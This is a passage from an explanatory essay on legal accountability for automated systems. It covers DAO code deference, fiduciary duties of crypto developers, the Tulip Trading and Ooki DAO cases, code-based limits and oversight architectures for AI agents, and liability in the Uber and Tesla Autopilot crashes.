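If courts can overrule a smart contract, its users may lose the certainty they wanted. An order to freeze one member's money might also stop a program that thousands of others depend on. Hinkes examines how DAOs try to prevent this by persuading members to accept whatever the code does, which he calls "code deference".

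Unlike The DAO, the investment groups MetaCartel Ventures and The LAO formed limited liability companies in Delaware. MetaCartel Ventures treats certain exceptional results as errors and sends them to an internal dispute process. Its members promise, as far as the law allows, not to sue over other results. The LAO treats an action by its software as if a majority of members had approved it in writing. A member can still go to court but has fewer grounds for claiming that the action was unauthorised.

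Hinkes concludes that without significant legal reform, neither code nor contract can prevent a lawsuit. Agreements to defer to code can still make suing less attractive. Suppose an internal process pays members a quarter of what they lost, while a court would give them a 60% chance of recovering everything. Someone who lost $20,000 and faces legal costs of $9,000 can expect to gain $3,000 by suing, so she will take the $5,000 from the internal process. Someone who lost $2 million and faces legal costs of $200,000 can expect to gain $1 million by suing and $500,000 from the internal process, so she will sue. Code deference may therefore settle most disputes but not the largest ones.

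He also discusses two untested designs. In the first, members could agree that the outcome of the code is not an essential part of their bargain. In the second, the program could shut down and restore everyone to an earlier position if a member sued. The second design would discourage frivolous claims only if the shutdown hurt the person suing, and it would let any dissatisfied member threaten the rest.

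### Should developers be fiduciaries?

Walch proposes treating the most influential developers as fiduciaries, relying on a test by the scholar Tamar Frankel. Under that test, fiduciaries provide a service that often needs expertise, and they receive power or property to provide it. The people who depend on them risk abuse or incompetence, and neither those people nor the market can easily guard against it. Walch argues that these developers meet the test because most owners of cryptocurrency cannot evaluate code and have no practical way of checking the loyalty of each person who writes it.

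Developers can also have conflicts of interest. Walch points out that companies with a stake in Bitcoin have paid some of its leading developers, and that a developer of software for another currency, Zcash, quickly received money after threatening to quit and start a competitor unless he was paid. She adds that unhappy users' ability to sell does not make duties unnecessary, because shareholders can sell too and directors still owe duties.

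The objections are serious, and Walch sets out many of them herself. Some developers are volunteers, and few earn enough to justify the risk of being sued by everyone who owns the currency. No individual could compensate millions of users for a bad update. Users want different things, so almost any decision will disappoint some of them. Developers live in many countries and sometimes work anonymously. Most publish their code under licences that disclaim liability, although someone who bought cryptocurrency through an exchange may never have seen the licence. The threat of liability might drive careful people away, and one Ethereum developer had resigned over his personal legal risk.

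Frankel's test concentrates on power and vulnerability, but English law, under *Hopcraft*, also requires an undertaking to act for someone. Publishing free software is a weak basis for finding such an undertaking, while accepting a salary from a foundation to look after users' money would be a much stronger one.

A narrower duty, the duty of loyalty, would meet some of these objections. Honest mistakes do not breach it, and because disgorgement takes only the fiduciary's gain, the amount at stake does not grow with the number of users. Suppose a developer finds a flaw, bets £50,000 that the currency will fall, announces the flaw and doubles her money. She would have to give up the £50,000 profit, but a volunteer who overlooked the flaw would owe nothing. A legislature could impose this duty on anyone who holds an upgrade key or has the final say over new code, and require them to disclose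 who pays them.

### Tulip Trading

An English case nearly tested a much wider duty. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had taken the private keys to its bitcoin. A private key works like a password, and nobody can move the bitcoin without it. The bitcoin was worth about $4 billion in April 2021, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors* (2023). Tulip sued developers of four bitcoin networks and asked the court to make them write a patch, a small software change that would give it back control of the bitcoin.

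The developers denied having such power. The High Court's judgment in *Tulip Trading Limited v Bitcoin Association for BSVA & Ors* (2022) records that they described themselves as part of a large, shifting group of contributors and said miners would refuse to run the patch. Tulip replied that miners who rejected an update would lose business, and that the developers who mattered were all defendants and would have to obey the court. In the Ethereum episode, most miners adopted the developers' change but a minority refused, which gives some support to both sides.

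The High Court stopped the claim at an early stage in March 2022. According to the New Law Journal, the court reasoned that Bitcoin owners could not realistically be said to have entrusted their property to a changing and unidentified group of developers. The judge also objected that a fiduciary owes undivided loyalty, yet the patch would benefit Tulip alone (Linklaters' *Who is responsible?*).

The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023 and allowed the claim to continue. According to Charles Russell Speechlys, the court found it realistic to argue that a network's developers were a well enough defined group to owe duties, and that they had taken on a role in which they made discretionary decisions about other people's property on those people's behalf. On this argument, the developers therefore owed users single-minded loyalty, which included not acting in their own interest. White &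 Case quotes the court as saying that the duty might realistically extend to introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety.

The court had to decide only whether Tulip had a real prospect of success, so the case did not establish that developers are fiduciaries. Lord Justice Birss wrote that there was much to be said for a duty "if the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really is a myth", a passage quoted at the start of Clifford Chance's *Is the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really a myth?* (2023). The New Law Journal (2023) reported lawyers' warnings that developers could face billion-dollar claims from people they had never had contact with.

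Tulip's claim never went to trial. Wright had long said he was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, but in separate proceedings the High Court found that he was not, and that his attempts to prove it were "a most serious abuse" of the court's process (Morgan Lewis' *Bitcoin Identity Trial Concludes Dr. Craig Wright Is Not the Creator* (2024)). Tulip's claim ended with a notice of discontinuance on 16 April 2024, according to LexisNexis.

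The case shows why it would be unwise to make developers investigate every report of a stolen key. Other people had claimed one of Tulip's two addresses, and a developer who believed the wrong claimant would have given away a fortune. It would be safer for a court to decide who owns the bitcoin first and then order those who control the software to act. Wright's own company was developing software that would let one of the networks freeze assets and return them case by case. This would help genuine victims, but it would also create a powerful new override that someone could abuse.

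### Suing a DAO

Shortly before the 2021 theft, the founders of bZx transferred control of their service to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, they hoped the transfer would shield the service from regulation. In 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading service. It delivered the court papers through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

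The judge held that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no company. He also told the CFTC to serve the two founders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close.

The CFTC treated token holders as members if they had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part. Someone who voted against an illegal product could count as a member, while a large investor who never voted would not.

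Victims of the theft brought their own claim, and in 2023 another federal judge in California found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts. A person with $100 of voting tokens might therefore owe far more than she invested, even if she had no say over how the developers secured their keys.

Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a DAO to register as a limited liability company, which protects its members' other assets. Unless the DAO's documents provide otherwise, members owe one another no fiduciary duties, only good faith and fair dealing. A 2024 statute also gives limited liability to non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members. Both statutes give claimants an organisation to sue, but it may have little money, and its most powerful members may owe no duty of loyalty.

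The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2024 that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) did not currently need a special type of legal entity. DAOs differ too much for one form to suit them all, and participants who do nothing to organise themselves may legally be partners. The Commission suggested considering a new limited liability form for non-profit groups in general. In 2021, it had concluded that ordinary contract law could deal with smart contracts. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which followed the Commission's recommendations, confirms that digital assets can be property even if they fit neither of the traditional categories.

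The US House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025, and Senate committees then worked on their own versions. Under the House text, people who only publish software or help run a network would be exempt from many of the rules for financial intermediaries but would remain liable for fraud. The text would not make developers fiduciaries. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, covers stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value. It requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or block stablecoins, so they must include a human override that some designers would have preferred to leave out.

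### Using code alongside law

Code works better as a limit on people who also owe legal duties than as a replacement for those duties. The simplest limit is a spending cap. If a payment program lets an AI agent spend no more than £5,000 a day and someone reviews its payments every seven days, the agent can lose at most £35,000 between reviews. The people who set the cap and review the payments still need to be accountable for doing so properly.

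A delay gives others time to object. The pension fund's program could publish any proposed change to its settings and wait 48 hours before applying it. The four-week wait helped rescue The DAO's investors, but Beanstalk's one-day wait didn't help because nobody acted. A delay also holds up urgent repairs, so the trustees would need an emergency procedure.

Multi-signature systems require several people to approve a transaction. The idea is much older than computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part bronze tiger from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured soldiers, except when beacon fires signalled an emergency. Multi-signature systems fail if one person can obtain enough keys. Ronin, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, required five signatures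 out of nine. In March 2022 thieves stole more than $600 million from it after breaking into one company that held four keys and had access to a fifth.

Code can also protect evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a record, and even the smallest change to the record changes the hash, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Tulip*. If each entry in the bank's log contains the hash of the previous entry, and an employee edits last March's record, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match. The bank could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, so it should lodge a recent hash with an outsider every day. This exposes later alterations but not a lie in the original entry.

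### Authority that software can only narrow

AI agents make such limits more urgent because they act faster than a person can approve their actions. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed an architecture that would register each AI agent to a responsible person or company and attach written legal terms to it, with a version that computers can apply. Before the agent acts, a separate program would check the action against these terms. The program could allow the action, deny it, forward it to another part of the system for a decision, or refer it to the responsible person.

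An AI agent can delegate only authority it already has. If a bank lets an agent make payments of up to £5,000, that agent could give a second agent a limit of £1,000, but not £6,000. The bank remains responsible for what the second agent does, even after that agent has finished its task and no longer exists.

The proposal also includes software that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. If she has refused thirty late-night payments to new recipients, it can start refusing similar ones itself, but if she has approved thirty, it can only suggest a new rule, which takes effect once she accepts it. A faulty or manipulated learning program might therefore fail to stop a harmful payment, but it could not authorise one that the terms prohibit.

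This asymmetry makes sense when refusing is the safer mistake. It is less reassuring when an AI agent pays housing benefit, because narrowing the agent's authority could leave a tenant unable to pay rent. The proposal addresses part of this problem by limiting how far the software may narrow an agent's authority, because a wrongful refusal could break a contract.

The responsible person can still approve without thinking. Blycha and colleagues would record each approval under her name and restrict the AI agent if it referred too many cases to her, but they accept that their system cannot guarantee the quality of her judgement. Rules written in advance can also miss something important. An AI agent could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them all about prices. A second program could compare the agent's messages with a legal standard written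 in words, but that program might make mistakes too.

Like paired human reviewers, several safeguards help most if they fail independently, so Blycha and colleagues recommend using different models and separate organisations. They have not yet tested how much the full system would reduce unlawful conduct, and they have an interest in its success because they invite governments and companies to discuss using it commercially. An AI agent running on someone's own hardware could also avoid registration, although banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with it.

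### Could rules replace the manager?

Fagan takes a more favourable view of automation and expects discretion to lose value where a machine can compute the right decision. Companies could move activities that need no manager into separate entities and put detailed instructions in the charter, by-laws or a contract. Owners might even leave general monitoring to machines.

Code could plausibly replace court-enforced duties in routine work such as an automated newsletter, which can collect articles, send them out and take payments with little human judgement. Fagan acknowledges that no company today has eliminated managers' discretion, so his argument is about what may become efficient in particular areas.

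But he sees a new problem. If the newsletter outlives the record of who owns it, the program could go on trading with nobody to pay its taxes. He turns to old rules of property law. If such a program runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that user should own it. If it runs on a large provider's cloud servers, the first person to gain access and take custody should generally become the owner, with a bounty if the program would not otherwise be worth claiming. The new owner would have to pay the tax and then decide whether to change the program, switch it off or leave it running.

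## Who pays when an overseen system causes harm?

Since software cannot pay damages, the cost of its failures falls on the operator, her employer, the maker, an insurer or the victim. The operator is often the easiest to blame, because she was present. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes operators who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

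One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots whose job was mostly to monitor computers. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

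Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the software, and the technicians could not have seen the fault on their screens. Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, so her idea does not determine who should pay. But public blame can influence prosecutors and juries, and it may stop injured people from suing if they believe they caused the accident.

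### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software's designers had also stopped it from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to intervene.

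Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming video throughout the trip, and she had spent nearly a third of that time looking down. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had made the driver's attention more important but did little to check it. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the radars. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew about the risk.

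Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged its backup driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as the lawyer Nanda Min Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

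Htin sees Vasquez's distraction as the normal response of a human brain to passive monitoring. That would excuse a wandering mind better than it excuses streaming video while supervising a car. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber should therefore have expected it, which strengthens the case against the company but does not remove the case against her. The agency named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Its report does not decide legal fault, and a federal statute bars using the report in civil claims for damages.

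### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee was a customer driving his own car, so, unlike Vasquez, he had no employer who might share the blame.

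In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported the sums:

| Part of the award | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Tesla's 33% | $42.6 million | Tesla |
| Compensation, McGee's 67% | $86.4 million | Nobody under this verdict |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla |

Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the victims earlier. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of the compensation, so punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes.

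Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed, and Tesla said he had accepted responsibility "from day one" (Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). But the jury found that Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads other than highways, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) treats the verdict as a warning that juries may not accept blaming the driver as a defense. The jurors assigned more blame to McGee than to Tesla, but they did not think his fault excused the company.

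Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal, warning that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total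 would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

The victims replied in September that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was undecided at that point.

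### When is a precaution owed?

To decide whether someone took reasonable care, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It happens to come from a case about a missing operator. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He held that a precaution is owed if

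B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so *P* has to be the reduction in probability that the precaution brings.

Suppose a bank faces a 5% risk each year that a bad approval in its fraud department will cause a $20 million loss. A second reviewer would cut the risk to 3% and cost $200,000 a year. The reduction is worth 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. That is twice the cost, so the bank is negligent if it does not hire the reviewer.

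This assumes that the bank has no cheaper way to reduce the risk. If an automatic check costing $50,000 a year would cut the risk from 5% to 3.5%, it would be worth $300,000, and the bank should install it first. A second reviewer would then cut the risk only from 3.5% to 3%, which is worth $100,000, so the bank would no longer have a duty to add one.

Courts rarely have figures this good. A risk also looks more obvious after an accident than before it, and Htin thinks this problem is worse with deep learning because even the developers may be unable to explain the failure. He also points out that a doctor may have no way to verify a tumour that only the software can detect. The burden of verifying it is then practically infinite, so she is not negligent. But the hospital could have tested the software on patients whose diagnoses it already knew.

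The formula is therefore useful only once we have asked who could have taken the precaution. The bank's existing reviewer cannot hire a colleague, even if she is threatened with having to pay $20 million. The precautions she can take are opening the file and reporting that she has too little time.

The bank can hire the second reviewer but may not want to if other people bear the loss. Hiring her would cost $200,000 whether or not the harm occurred. If the $20 million loss would fall on customers, and they would win compensation only 40% of the time, hiring her would save the bank an average of only $160,000 in compensation. The bank has a financial reason to hire her only if it expects to pay for at least half of the harm.

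Htin draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the least expense. Different parties can be the cheapest avoiders of different causes of the same accident. If a developer can add a warning about uncertain scores for $1 million, and 500 banks would otherwise each spend $10,000 to work around the lack of one, the developer should add it. But the developer does not know that one bank gives its reviewers 96 seconds per file, so that bank may be the cheapest avoider of errors caused by rushed review.

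### Five ways to place the cost

| Rule | Effect on care | Victim's chance of payment | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careless operator pays | Encourages care she can take, but changes nothing she does not control | Poor if the loss is large and she has no insurance | Fair for a free choice, unfair for an impossible task |
| The employer pays for its staff's negligence | Gives the employer a reason to train, staff and supervise properly | Good if the employer is solvent | Fair in that the employer profits from the work and organises it |
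| The maker pays for defects | Encourages safer design, but less careful use if the user pays nothing | Good, once the victim proves a defect | Fair for a bad design, less so for reckless misuse |
| Everyone at fault pays a share | Gives each party some reason to take care | Depends on who covers a share that somebody cannot pay | Fair if the court can measure the shares |
| The operator has immunity, and somebody else answers | Puts pressure on the company behind the system | Good only if the law names a payer | Fair if she had no duty to watch |

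Suppose a freelance operator (40% at fault) and a software maker (60% at fault) cause a victim to lose $1 million. The operator has $50,000 and no insurance. If each is liable only for its own share, the victim receives $650,000. Under joint and several liability, which makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, the victim receives the full $1 million because the maker pays whatever the operator cannot. The maker then pays more than its share, but many legal systems prefer this to leaving an innocent victim with part of the loss.

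Employer liability avoids most of this problem because the employer usually has money or insurance. In theory an English employer can recover the damages from the careless employee, as an insurer did in 1957 after a lorry driver injured his own father at work. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately done wrong. The operator still has a reason to be careful because she may lose her job. Employer liability does not help the victim when the operator, like McGee, was nobody's employee.

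The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest example of immunity. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could drive but leaves the driving to an authorised system. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, she generally commits no offence. A company must register as the "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to regulators for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car issues a valid request with enough notice, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

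Her immunity does not stop the victim from being paid. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates people injured while an automated car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The victim does not have to find out whether the software or a sensor failed. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested it.

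Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified, because the Act covers only cars that are safe without anyone monitoring them, and both of theirs needed constant monitoring. Drivers of partly automated cars keep full legal responsibility and must also monitor the car, a task people do poorly.

### The law and insurance in 2026

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. For example, a bank sued by a customer for freezing his account could not defend itself by arguing that its AI agent acted on its own.

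The statute does not make the bank liable automatically. The customer still has to prove his case, and the bank can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, including the operator, was at fault. A company that can no longer blame its software therefore has slightly more reason to keep a human operator it can blame instead. The bank would gain little by blaming its own employee, because it is normally liable for her negligence, but a software maker could blame a customer's staff.

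In Europe, claims against an operator or her employer still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

Whether a victim is paid may depend on the defendant's insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general business liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. These clauses would not affect a program that only calculates fraud scores, because it is not generative AI, but they could apply to an AI agent that writes to customers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for almost any use of AI, for some policies that insure directors or insure against professional mistakes. Other insurers sell separate cover for AI failures.

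Htin hopes that insurers will act as informal regulators, since they see accidents from many firms and can charge careless ones more. The bank's second reviewer, for example, reduces the expected loss by $400,000, so an insurer that covers the whole loss could offer a $300,000 discount for hiring her and still save money. The bank would save $100,000 after paying her. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the bank would have no financial reason to hire her.

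An exclusion ends this influence but makes the bank bear the loss itself, which may make a large bank more careful. A small clinic that could pay only about $1 million of a $20 million judgment is deterred less by the other $19 million, and its patients may go without compensation.

### Should liability move outside the loop?

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Charlotte Tschider (2024) argues for moving liability from operators to the people who select the data and design, train and test the system. She warns that companies may use operators as legal protection, and that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Makers have long defended themselves by blaming user error, and a human in the loop gives them more opportunities to do so.

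Contracts can make this worse. A supplier may limit its liability, disclaim warranties or require the customer to cover its losses. If the bank's vendor limited its liability to a year's licence fee of $300,000, the bank would bear $19.7 million of a $20 million loss from a software error, even if its own staff did their jobs well. Tschider wants a statute that regulates design, testing and later monitoring, because an injured person cannot renegotiate a contract between two companies.

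Her argument is strong when the operator's task was impossible, but weaker when only the operator could have acted. Only McGee could have looked back at the road, although Tesla could have designed the car to require his attention or to block Autopilot there. If makers had to pay for the harm caused by every reckless customer, careful customers would face higher prices. Makers might also remove overrides, including some that a competent operator needs.

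Htin prefers negligence to strict liability for developers because he worries that strict liability would burden innovation and make them pay for misuse they could not foresee. After an unexplained harm, he would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Courts can apply this test more easily than an open question about reasonable care. But a developer with excellent paperwork could escape liability for a dangerous product, and the victim would bear the loss.

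Under a sensible division, the operator would remain responsible for things she chose to do, such as streaming video, while the cost of ordinary lapses in attention would move to the organisation that relied on her constant attention.

### Authority, information, time and fault

Four questions can help a court apply this division, and they build on the conditions that Crootof and colleagues suggest for holding a person in the loop responsible:

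- Authority: could she have prevented the harm, without being punished for trying?
- Information: did she know, or could she have found out, that she needed to act?
- Time: did she have long enough to understand the problem and respond?
- Fault: did she do less than a reasonable person would have done in her position?

An operator should bear legal responsibility only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the operator lacked authority, information or time, the claim should be against whoever controlled what was missing, such as the bank that allowed its reviewer 96 seconds for a six-minute check. The same test applies to companies, and more than one party can meet it.

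| | Vasquez | Uber | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could brake or steer | Chose the staffing and the safety systems | Could brake or steer | Controlled where Autopilot would work |
| Information | Could have seen Herzberg by looking up | Had caught 18 drivers using phones | Knew he was not watching the road | Had warnings from the NTSB |
| Time | Two to four seconds, if attentive | About five months after removing the second employee | Could have slowed down before reaching for the phone | More than a year and a half |
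| Fault | Streamed video while supervising the car | Rarely watched its recordings | Looked for a phone at 62 mph | Yes, according to the jury |

The warnings to Tesla date from 2017, when the NTSB responded to an earlier fatal crash by asking six carmakers, including Tesla, to detect more reliably whether drivers were paying attention and to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's entry for fault could change if the appeal court accepts its argument that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee's entry for information is also open to some dispute, because the victims say he had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. That might explain why he trusted the car, but he still knew he was looking at the floor.

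Both drivers meet the test, so neither was simply a moral crumple zone. Both companies also meet it, on the facts the NTSB and the jury found. The test does not determine what percentages a jury should choose, but a jury could reasonably start by comparing the precautions each party missed. McGee could have left his phone on the floor without losing anything. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot through software, although customers would have lost a feature they liked. That comparison is consistent with a larger share for McGee and a substantial one for Tesla.

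The outcome in Arizona is harder to defend. The test supports holding Vasquez responsible, and a criminal case against a company can be difficult to prove. But prosecutors charged only her, even though Uber had more authority, more information and far more time than she did.
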